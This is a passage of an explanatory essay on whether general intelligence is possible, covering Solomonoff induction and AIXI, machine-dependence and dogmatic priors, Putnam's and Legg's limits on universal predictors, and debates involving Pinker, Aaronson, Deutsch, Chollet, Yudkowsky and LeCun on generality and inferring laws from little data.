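In 2000 Hutter extended the theory to an agent that acts, called AIXI. At each step the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that take the actions as input and calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Each possible environment *ν* starts with a weight of about 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) and loses weight relative to those that predict the history better.

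A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value of

the sum, over all environments *ν*, of 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) × (the policy's expected reward in *ν*),

where later rewards count for less. A physician who worked like this would start with every computable theory of how patients respond to treatment. In choosing a drug, the physician would consider how it might help this patient and what its result might teach about later ones.

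In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measured it with the same weighted sum, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. This seemed to give general intelligence a precise mathematical definition without reference to any particular subject.

### Which laws, and which machine?

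The guarantee covers only computable laws. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a mild restriction, because physicists know of no physical system whose behaviour a computer could not in principle calculate. Computable laws can account for quantum randomness by giving probabilities. Sterkenburg replies that computability is still an assumption about the world, and is hard to test. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, was not subject to the same computational limits as statisticians.

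The learner can also do well outside those limits. A coin's chance of landing heads might be a number that no program can calculate, but computable numbers come as close to it as one likes. Rathmanner and Hutter report more generally that if the total error of some computable predictor stays limited, in a sense they make precise, then so does that of Solomonoff's learner. The learner therefore needs a world that *some* program could predict well, which is a weaker condition than having computable laws.

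The choice of universal machine is harder to defend. Suppose machines U and V are both universal, and a program of *c* bits makes U imitate V. Any program for V then works on U with those *c* bits in front, so for every string *x*,

*K*(*x*) on U ≤ *K*(*x*) on V + *c*.

This is the *invariance theorem*. The constant *c* does not depend on *x*, so it matters less as the data grow. If *c* is 2,000 bits, moving from V to U adds at most 693 to the upper bound on total squared error. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

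In the short run, a learner using a bad machine can make almost any prediction. Suppose the program "print 01 twenty times, then 1s forever" has 3 bits on some machine, not 22. After twenty repetitions of 01, a learner using that machine gives odds of 512 to 1 that the next bit is a 1. If the next bit is a 0, the learner drops that program and recovers. But the machine could have many more such versions of Goodman's "grue", each with a break at a later point.

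Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complicated, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1 bit. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance that arises only with absurdly designed machines. Sterkenburg takes it more seriously. For any two fixed machines, the two complexities per bit of data converge as the data grow, but for a fixed set of data, such as a physician's forty test results, we can choose two machines whose complexities differ by as much as we like.

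Researchers have looked for a "natural" universal machine to decide which one to use. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they imitate one another. He hoped the weights would reach a stable pattern, but he proved that no such pattern exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

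### Priors that never wear off

A bad choice of universal machine can do permanent harm to an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed this with a *dogmatic prior*, which gives high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from that policy.

Suppose the fixed policy is to treat every fever by bloodletting, and AIXI starts out 99% sure that any other treatment will lead to zero reward forever. It spreads the other 1% of its belief across all computable environments in the usual way. Trying a drug then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, because the chance of any reward is at most 1%. If half the patients recover anyway, bloodletting has an expected reward of about 0.5, so AIXI keeps bleeding its patients. The two hypotheses differ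 only in what would happen after another treatment, so no result of bloodletting can change the 99%.

A learner that only predicts does not have this problem, because its predictions don't affect the data it receives. The machine behind this dogmatic prior can simulate the original machine with about 7 extra bits, which would raise the limit on a pure predictor's total squared error by less than 3. The invariance theorem gives AIXI no comparable protection.

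AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about better actions because it does not try them. In Leike and Hutter's example, a task rewards each correctly predicted bit, and a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The measure of intelligence has the same weakness. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal machine on which it has nearly the highest possible score. AIXI can score close to the minimum if its machine differs from the one used in the test. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and his co-author Leike conclude that it is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine. This removes the main reason to call AIXI the best agent in any absolute sense.

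Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent randomly picks an environment according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Such an agent would sometimes try a drug. But enough exploration to guarantee success in every computable environment can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent that has to take actions it already considers very likely to be extremely harmful. Similarly, a physician who tested every substance in the pharmacy on patients would eventually find the best drug, but many patients would die in the process.

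### Why no computer can do it

To calculate *M*(*x*), a computer must determine which programs ever produce *x*. Some run for a very long time first, and no general method can tell whether a program that has produced no output yet will eventually do so. A computer can run all programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it produces *x*. This total rises towards *M*(*x*), but nobody can tell in general how far it still has to go. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can move up or down as the calculation continues.

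No computer can calculate the predictions of a universal learner, meaning one that would eventually detect every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in an argument against Carnap's inductive logic.

For any given learner, the proof builds a sequence that the learner fails to predict. Each bit is the one the learner considers less likely after seeing the previous bits, or 0 if it considers both equally likely. The sequence is computable because the learner is, but the learner never gives the correct next bit a probability above 50%, however many bits it has seen.

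We can try this on Laplace's rule of succession, which is also Carnap's second weighting.

- At the start, 0 and 1 both have a probability of 1/2, so we write 0.
- After one 0, the rule gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write 1.
- After 01, both are at 1/2 again, so we write 0.
- After 010, the rule gives 1 a probability of 2/5, so we write 1.

The result is the simple alternating sequence 010101…. Laplace's rule cannot detect this pattern because it only counts the 0s and 1s. We could add a method that detects it, but the same construction would then produce a more complicated sequence that defeats the improved learner. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding many such methods makes the learner much slower and still leaves some sequence on which a rival can beat it by an unlimited margin.

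Solomonoff's learner meets Putnam's first condition but not the second. Programmers work around this by narrowing the range of laws. *Context tree weighting*, a data compression method that Rathmanner and Hutter describe, considers every way of basing the next bit on some of the most recent bits. If it looks back at most five bits, there are 458,330 ways to choose which recent patterns to distinguish, and with six bits there are about 200 billion. The method can still compute the weighted average over all of them quickly. But a version that looks back twenty bits can't learn a law in which each bit repeats the one a thousand places earlier.

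### Must a powerful learner be complicated?

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short, computable program can learn every pattern up to some high level of complexity, a possibility Putnam's argument leaves open. In Legg's setting, a predictor guesses each next bit outright, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors.

The program that defeats a predictor needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to output the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence it produces is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. Any predictor that can learn all sequences with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n* bits.

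Predictors that powerful do exist, and they can be only slightly longer than *n* bits. Legg's construction contains the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on writing forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits until that many have written enough output, then stops waiting for the others and follows one that matches the data. But no general method can calculate this number for every *n*, so somebody would have to supply it.

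Legg also showed that mathematicians cannot find these predictors by proof once *n* is large enough. If they could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some predictor learned every sequence of up to *n* bits, then print that predictor. The program would need little more than the number *n*, so it would be a short description of the predictor, which the first theorem rules out. Legg estimated that the limit is about 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

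These results suggest that a general learner needs a great deal of built-in information if it must learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. But simple predictors can learn some complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever. The sequences that require complicated predictors are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program writes the *n*th bit within 2^*n* steps, once *n* is large enough. That includes any sequence a practical computer could produce at length.

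That short predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps before predicting the next bit. After 100 bits of data, one prediction could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg's work shows that a compact general learner exists for the patterns people are likely to meet, but its only example is far too slow to use.

### Does explaining generalisation require Solomonoff?

Modern AI systems often do well on problems unlike those in their training data, and researchers disagree about whether Solomonoff's theory helps explain this. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026), Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the theory is essential to an explanation. They reason from the no-free-lunch theorems that an explanation of a learner's success must account for the bias it started with.

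They agree that program length is a poor absolute measure of simplicity. They suggest measuring how *accessible* information is to someone who already has certain resources. For example, one can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out, sending a compressed file, or giving a short command that downloads it. For a reader who has memorised the play, the title is enough. They call all the information a reasoner already has its *information vantage point*.

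Formally, the universal machine gets a second input, *q*, which contains all this information and might be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A short program can then look up a textbook or a programming language in *q*, so predictors that use them get a high weight. More information does not always help. In a library of every possible 410-page book, the directions to a particular book would usually be as long as the book.

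Their main theorem compares this learner with any rival program. Loss is measured in bits, so a prediction that gives 50% probability to what happens has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives 25% has a loss of 2. The learner's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and *q* does not, plus a constant. A program that contained the results of next year's drug trials could easily beat the learner. But Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create such information, so nobody could write the rival without having the results.

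The theorem also shows how much prior knowledge can help. Without *q*, the learner could lose by up to ten million bits to a program that contained a ten-million-bit medical textbook. Including the textbook in *q* removes most of that disadvantage.

They acknowledge that their evidence about real AI systems is preliminary. For example, they cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionately large share of a wide neural network's possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A network with randomly chosen settings that fits its training data is therefore likely to be fairly simple. Nobody knows whether this bias toward simplicity extends to everything a short program can compute, or how it affects the methods people actually use to train networks.

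Sterkenburg, writing in March 2026, is much more sceptical. He argues that the guarantee of eventual success comes from giving every computable law *some* weight, and does not depend on giving simple laws more weight. He therefore doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

He is right about eventual success, but the weights affect the speed of learning. For any prior, total squared error is at most half the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the true law's weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so no prior can give a high weight to every law. Favouring short programs helps if the laws we meet tend to be short on the chosen machine, and whether they do is a fact about the world.

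Sterkenburg also objects to treating Solomonoff's learner as a "gold standard" for machine learning to approach. For any computable method, one could design a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation to the ideal, so the label doesn't distinguish one computable method from another. Every computable approximation also loses what made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable laws. He suggests that the ideal then offers only the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

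Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who gave small neural networks random settings and recorded the yes-or-no functions they computed. Functions that a standard compression program could describe briefly came up far more often than others. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, but he denies that it links these networks to a universal standard of simplicity. The finding identifies one particular bias, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data suit that bias.

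Ebtekar and colleagues answer the objection about the choice of machine well, because a learner's existing information is less arbitrary than a preference for some programming language. They have less to offer on approximation, because their theorem is about an ideal with unlimited computing time, and a real network might generalise well for reasons that depend on its design and data. They call their approach "the only known answer" to where bias comes from. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that every explanation requires their approach.

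Both papers count against the idea that logic without premises is enough for general intelligence. Solomonoff's theory supports general learning from data, because its learner needs no built-in facts about any subject and the laws of probability determine how it responds to evidence. But those laws don't determine its starting weights, which must come from either a choice of universal machine or a store of earlier information. For example, before seeing any patients, a learner based on one universal machine may assign a 90% chance of recovery and a learner based on another may assign 10%, without either violating logic.

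## Does every step from problem to solution need specific laws or feedback?

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that there is any general problem-solving method for engineers to discover. He explains why in an essay that appears, with a reply, in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). The two were arguing about whether larger language models would lead to general intelligence.

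### Pinker's argument, step by step

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. Using information means carrying out computations that embody the laws governing the world. These include cause and effect and statistical regularities as well as logic.
3. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so something outside the system, such as evolution or an engineer, has to supply it.
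4. No physical system knows all the laws of its world "down to the last butterfly wing-flap".
5. There are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
6. There will therefore be no "omnipotent superintelligence or wonder algorithm", only "better and better gadgets".

In Pinker's basketball example, whether a strategy is clever or stupid can depend on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it is playing under professional or college rules.

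The first four steps of the argument are hard to dispute, and the second is enough to show that general intelligence can't rest on logic without premises. But Pinker counted logic among the laws, so he did not claim that every step towards a solution needs a law of medicine or a new experiment. In the earlier proof that drug A would cure the patient, the first two lines needed medical knowledge but the last two did not.

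The third step is true, but it does not mean that each goal needs its own mechanism. The General Problem Solver took its goal as an input. A car's navigation system can use the same program to plan a route to any of millions of addresses.

Step 5 does not follow from the others. Each pair of numbers makes a different multiplication problem, but schoolchildren learn one method for all of them. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, made this point in a comment, saying that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A professional basketball team has to shoot within 24 seconds and a men's college team within 30. Holding the ball for 27 seconds is therefore legal only in the college game, but the same coach can read both rulebooks and plan for either.

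Nobody knows every law in advance, but a reasoner might still be able to discover the ones it needs. Pinker's argument is therefore compatible with two versions of the claim: logic with given premises, and general learning from data. To rule out general learning, he would have to show that the *methods* for acquiring laws must also differ between environments. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method is best in all possible environments, but nearly all of those environments have no pattern to learn.

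Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, an account of how an ideal reasoner should behave. Another reader pointed to AIXI, a model of this kind that Hutter had described 22 years earlier. However, AIXI depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, which would have supported Pinker's argument.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he could not define general intelligence, and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said in any situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would take about nine hours to reach special relativity, which he published in 1905, and a few days to reach general relativity, which he published in 1915. If thinking is a form of computation, such an AI is possible in principle, because a computer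 could simulate Einstein's neurons.

Pinker replied that Einstein was not a genius at everything, since he was wrong about quantum physics and thought in the early 1950s that only a world government could keep humanity from destroying itself. Pinker added that a machine that gave such advice in seconds would not obviously be superintelligent.

Pinker's second reply was that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching faster by a constant factor hardly helps. If the number doubles with each extra bit of length, as it does for computer programs, a searcher who works a thousand times faster (about 2¹⁰) can cover theories that are only about ten bits longer, or little more than one typed character. Pinker concluded that progress depends on searching the tiny region where true theories are likely to be. He added that experiments would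 still take as long as they do now.

Aaronson called Pinker's point about search a "switcheroo", and he is right. His example took an AI that was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the possible theories and made it faster. Pinker's calculation applies to a blind search, which nobody had proposed. Aaronson chose to increase the AI's speed, rather than its skill at finding shortcuts, because he wanted to assume only what was clearly possible.

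Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had taken part in the same email debates, raised a better objection in the comments. He argued that if we sped up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, we would probably get thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough, even if that scientist's IQ matched Einstein's. Davis agreed that a fast Einstein might have written the great papers of 1905 within a day, but he thought nobody could be confident how much more would have followed.

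The simulated Einstein starts with everything he had learned by 1904 and a brain shaped by evolution and years of study, so the example doesn't show that intelligence can do without specific knowledge. But it counts against Pinker's sixth step, because nobody had built relativity into Einstein. He found laws that were new to everyone, using the same general kind of brain that produced germ theory and *Pride and Prejudice*.

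### The sceptic of the general-purpose computer

In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can list Superman's powers, such as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, but no single physiology produces them. People have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, and each depends on a different technology.

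Aaronson answered with the example of a computer, which lets people talk to friends, play music, read books, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations, all by manipulating symbols. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears such a device described and asks why anyone would expect one "superpower" to do such different things. The objection would have sounded reasonable at the time, even though it was wrong.

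The comparison shows that unrelated tasks don't necessarily need different machines, but it shows less about whether they need different knowledge. The same computer can keep a calendar, play music and order food, but it needs a different program for each. People had to supply most of the methods one task at a time.

Pinker made a similar point about driving. The goal is simple and a driver controls only three things, but after huge investments AI still seemed "years if not decades" from surpassing people. The progress had come from "enormous engineering ingenuity specifically directed at the problem". Aaronson thought the disagreement was largely about timescales. He argued that someone who warned early computer designers that each task would be hard would have been giving good advice, but would have been wrong to conclude that a general-purpose computer made no sense.

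Aaronson thought the best driverless cars, such as Waymo's, were already nearly as safe as human drivers, at least as taxis in a city with detailed maps. Waymo now runs a commercial driverless taxi service in several American cities. These cars are specialized for driving, so their success fits Pinker's account of how engineers make progress, but it doesn't show whether a more general system could learn to drive as one task among many.

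### What a universal computer lacks

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who helped found quantum computing, thinks generality is the easy part. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast transcript, he argued from the theory of computation that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any physical object can, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer do whatever a brain does. The computer mainly lacks the knowledge to write that program.

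Pinker agreed that such a program must exist but saw little reason to want it. He argued that nobody asks for one machine that can fly across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery, and that specialised machines are more efficient. Deutsch gave the example of washing machines, whose electronics fifty years earlier could do nothing except run a washing machine. General-purpose chips then became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program one than to design a special circuit. Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on that chip. Deutsch accepted that some hardware would always be specialised, especially for input and output, but thought that the computing underneath could be general.

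Both men agreed that solving problems takes specific knowledge. Deutsch used this as an argument for generality, because nobody can say in advance which knowledge a problem will need. Suppose someone in 1900 had asked how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody would have expected the answer to involve uranium. A machine that could think about steam engines, batteries and sunlight but not about uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

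This example counts against the view that future machines will be separate gadgets. A gadget's designers decide what it can consider, and for a hard problem they may leave out the subject that contains the answer. But the example doesn't show that a general machine would have found the answer. Pinker pointed out that even chess has more possible positions than any computer could examine, so a problem solver has to ignore nearly everything. A machine that is free to consider uranium still needs a reason to do so, and in practice that reason came from physicists' experiments.

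Deutsch also held that a creative machine must be able to change its values, since it has to choose among steam, solar power and other paths. Pinker asked why a machine that could learn anything would also have to be able to adopt any goal. This is a good question, because a machine could compare these paths while keeping the single goal of producing electricity.

We can also prove that a program exists without knowing how to find it, as with Legg's powerful predictors. Deutsch said in the dialogue that he saw no sign yet of anyone achieving artificial general intelligence, though he expected someone would.

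### Chollet's octopus and Yudkowsky's coins

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning software Keras, tied intelligence even more closely to its surroundings. He did so in an essay arguing against an "intelligence explosion", which he describes in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* as an AI repeatedly improving its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted and answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

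Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and cited the no-free-lunch theorems. In his view, a problem-solving algorithm makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses. He asked whether a human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, since the brain has built-in expectations of hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a movable head. He also argued that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence.

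Yudkowsky replied with rules for predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and adjusts to the flips so far. The table compares their total losses in bits over 1,000 flips. Each prediction of 50% adds 1 bit to the loss, whichever way the coin lands.

| Rule | 730 heads in 1,000 | 70 heads in 1,000 | 500 heads in 1,000 |
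|---|---|---|---|
| Always give heads 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always give heads 73% | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 372 | 1,005 |

The specialised rule does only about 5 bits better than Laplace's on the coin it was made for, and more than 1,400 bits worse on the second coin. Laplace's rule is more general in that sense, with only a small loss in performance on the first coin.

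Laplace's rule still misses simple patterns that a person soon sees, such as alternating heads and tails. Yudkowsky ranked these predictors from worst to best as the fixed rule, Laplace's rule, a human, and Solomonoff's learner. The ranking holds for the kinds of patterns our world tends to produce, but not on average over all possible sequences.

In the octopus example, the part of the brain that controls movement may be like the fixed rule, unable to learn a new kind of body. Or it may be like a Laplace learner that starts as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, which slows its learning but doesn't prevent it. This learner first gives heads a probability of 73%. If the next 1,000 flips include only 70 heads, the probability falls to 143/1,100, or 13%. After 10,000 flips at the same rate, it is below 8%.

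Yudkowsky left open which of these describes the movement areas of the brain. But he noted that people have learned to drive cars and fly aircraft, which their ancestors never had to do, and he expected that they could also learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console. Children so rarely grew up without human company that natural selection would not have prepared them for it. Their failure to develop shows that the brain needs certain surroundings, but not how much of its ability comes from those surroundings.

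Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, which became far better at Go than any human after three days of playing against itself, with no record of human games. This is strong evidence that a system can rediscover and surpass a body of expert knowledge without a teacher. But the program had the exact rules of Go, so it could play as many games as it needed and always determine who had won. A physician testing drugs does not have such unlimited, accurate feedback.

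Chollet's later work is closer to general learning than his essay suggests. By 2019 he was defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how hard the tasks are. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a more recent post in which Chollet called intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit and compared improving it to making a ball rounder. To claim that learning ability has a ceiling, Chollet has to accept that such an ability exists.

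### Should one system do everything?

The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 was also partly about what to measure. LeCun had cited chess as evidence that human intelligence is specialised. According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied that it was amazing people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Losing to a computer shows that people are bad at searching through millions of known moves, but inventing the game takes a different ability, which the best chess programs lack.

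LeCun described intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, a definition general enough to fit a physician, a mechanic and a cat.

Hassabis did not think engineers had built a general system yet. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that he saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within the decade and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary.

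Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues made a fuller case for specialisation in a paper of February 2026. They argued that a system with limited energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, because spreading the energy over infinitely many leaves almost nothing for each. They also cited *negative transfer*, in which training a network on tasks with conflicting demands makes it worse at them. They thought that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should go to separate AI systems. Their favourite example of success was AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins.

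The argument about energy assumes that learning one task contributes nothing to another, which is often false. Someone who learns statistics once can use it in medicine, engineering and farming. How much learning one task helps with another is a question for experiments, and sometimes the result is negative transfer, where learning one task makes the learner worse at another.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish *domain knowledge* from *domain specialisation*. As computers become more powerful, they expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes. But the finished system will still do better if it works only on proteins. A general way of learning can thus produce specialists, just as law and medical students start with the same kind of brain but can't do each other's jobs ten years later.

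Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace general intelligence as the field's goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. They reject the word "general", but their goal is close to what Hassabis meant by it. It is also a form of general learning from data, with strong assumptions about the world to make the learning fast.

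### Generality by degrees

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020, Russell suggested starting from Go, which gives a way to make systems more general without a perfect definition. Researchers who have succeeded at Go usually look for a basic assumption that made it easy and try to do without it, rather than turn to a small variation such as chess with three queens.

| What holds in Go | What holds outside it | What a system then needs |
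|---|---|---|
| The player sees the whole board | Much of what matters is hidden | A way to infer hidden facts from observations over time |
| The player knows all the rules | Many of the rules are unknown | A way to learn the rules while acting |
| There are a couple of hundred legal moves | A body has about 600 muscles | A way to choose among vastly more actions |
| A game lasts a couple of hundred moves | Plans can last for years | A way to plan far ahead |

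Russell supposed that a person could activate each of about 600 muscles ten times a second. That makes about 6,000 signals a second, or more than a trillion in a little over five years. People plan a doctorate in larger units than muscle movements, such as taking a course or reading a book, and fill in the details later. Russell said in 2020 that AI researchers did not yet understand how a system could form such units for itself.

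Each ability in the last column applies to more than one subject. A method for inferring hidden facts, for example, could serve a physician, a detective or a poker player. But in the second row, the system no longer has the rules, so it has to get them from outside, either from someone who knows them or by observing what happens. Russell's approach therefore makes the mechanism more general but also makes the system more dependent on feedback.

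In his early work, Yudkowsky thought such a mechanism would have many parts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on one another. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as deduction or induction, would explain everything. Neural networks could learn many kinds of task, but he thought this made them generic rather than general.

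Pinker could have agreed with much of this, since he too described intelligence as a collection of mechanisms. But Yudkowsky concluded that a mind made of a hundred specialised parts could still be one general intelligence. His example was the heart, which is highly specialised but supplies oxygen to the whole body, whether the body is running, digesting or asleep. Memory and visual imagination may likewise be specialised by the job they do inside the mind rather than by subject.

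Yudkowsky's later writing focuses less on a system's parts and more on what it can learn. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, he and Nate Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, with some changes, also broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games, though they could not fetch milk from a shop. AlphaGo Zero was both simpler and stronger than its predecessor, which fits badly with Yudkowsky's earlier warnings against simplicity.

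Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging a system's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. They compare two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, avoid traffic at rush hour, and perhaps help to lay out the streets of another town. Both need specific facts about the town, and Beth needs more at first, but she is the more general navigator because of how she stores and uses those facts.

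Generality in this sense does not require a single scale of intelligence. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees outperform people on some tests of short-term memory, though people are more capable overall. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI system's failure at a seemingly obvious task does not by itself disprove outstanding general intelligence, and that a high IQ score does not prove broad ability. This view answers Pinker's complaint that people treat intelligence as a substance one can have more of, but still allows some systems to be more general than others.

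Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory of generality and that they cannot measure how varied a set of environments is. Comparing the generality of two systems is easy when one can do nearly everything the other can and much more, as AlphaGo's successors can relative to Deep Blue. It is much harder when one quickly learns new branches of medicine and the other quickly learns to control new kinds of robot.

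## How much can be inferred from little data, and what must be tested?

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one per second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change carries one bit. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when people have recorded 4,194,304 bits.

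The bits fit a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell, and neighbouring cells tend to be alike, as in a photograph. After years of work, there are two main theories. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a *cellular automaton*, a grid whose cells change step by step under fixed rules. Ten years later, a second grid begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like the leading automaton theories' predictions. By the fifth grid, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

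Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and would take it seriously, though as "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". The first frame might be enough if it also showed how a blade of grass bends.

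The scientists in the story succeed because Yudkowsky wrote it that way, so their success is not evidence for his claim. Even in the story, most of the planet's best minds could not decide between the two theories after ten years of thought, but could do so with about two minutes of new data.

### Counting evidence in bits

Yudkowsky based his confidence on counting how many hypotheses evidence can rule out. A yes-or-no answer can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, so 20 answers, or 20 bits, can cut a list of 1,048,576 down to one. Bits can also measure how strongly data favour one theory over another. If the data are 1,024 times as probable under one theory as under another, they favour the first by 10 bits.

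A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, has more than 7 million bits. The equations of general relativity might fit into a program of a few thousand bits. Under Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit of program halves a theory's starting weight, so a few thousand bits of evidence could raise the theory's probability from almost zero to near certainty. Three frames seem to provide thousands of times that much evidence.

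But a frame usually provides far less evidence on any one question than its size suggests. Yudkowsky himself noted that a reasoner cannot expect one bit to remove more than half of the remaining probability, that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. If two theories predict the same frame, seeing it leaves the odds between them unchanged.

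A theory also has to predict the pixels, so the program must describe a camera, a light source, an apple and a planet as well as the laws of physics. Most of the 7 million bits are about details like the colour of the apple's skin.

### What a falling apple can show

In *could a superintelligence deduce* (2023), the computational physicist titotal argued that a great deal could be learned from the first few video frames of an apple. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its centre shift more than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is accelerating. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less informative, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

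Even Newton's theory of gravity is hard to infer from such a video. In that theory all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 0.1 kg each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move little more than a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

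Other explanations fit the video at least as well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

General relativity is much harder still to detect. At the Earth's surface it changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, so the two theories' predictions for a one-metre fall differ by about a billionth of a metre. If each frame locates the apple to within a millimetre, one frame gives less than a trillionth of a bit of evidence about which theory is right. At thirty frames a second, collecting one bit would take more than a thousand years.

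A better camera would not solve the problem. The strength of gravity depends on the Earth's mass and the apple's distance from the Earth's centre, which the reasoner would have to estimate from the same video. In Newton's theory, raising the apple by three millimetres weakens gravity by about one part in a billion. A reasoner that saw a discrepancy of that size could explain it by slightly adjusting its estimate of the height or the mass.

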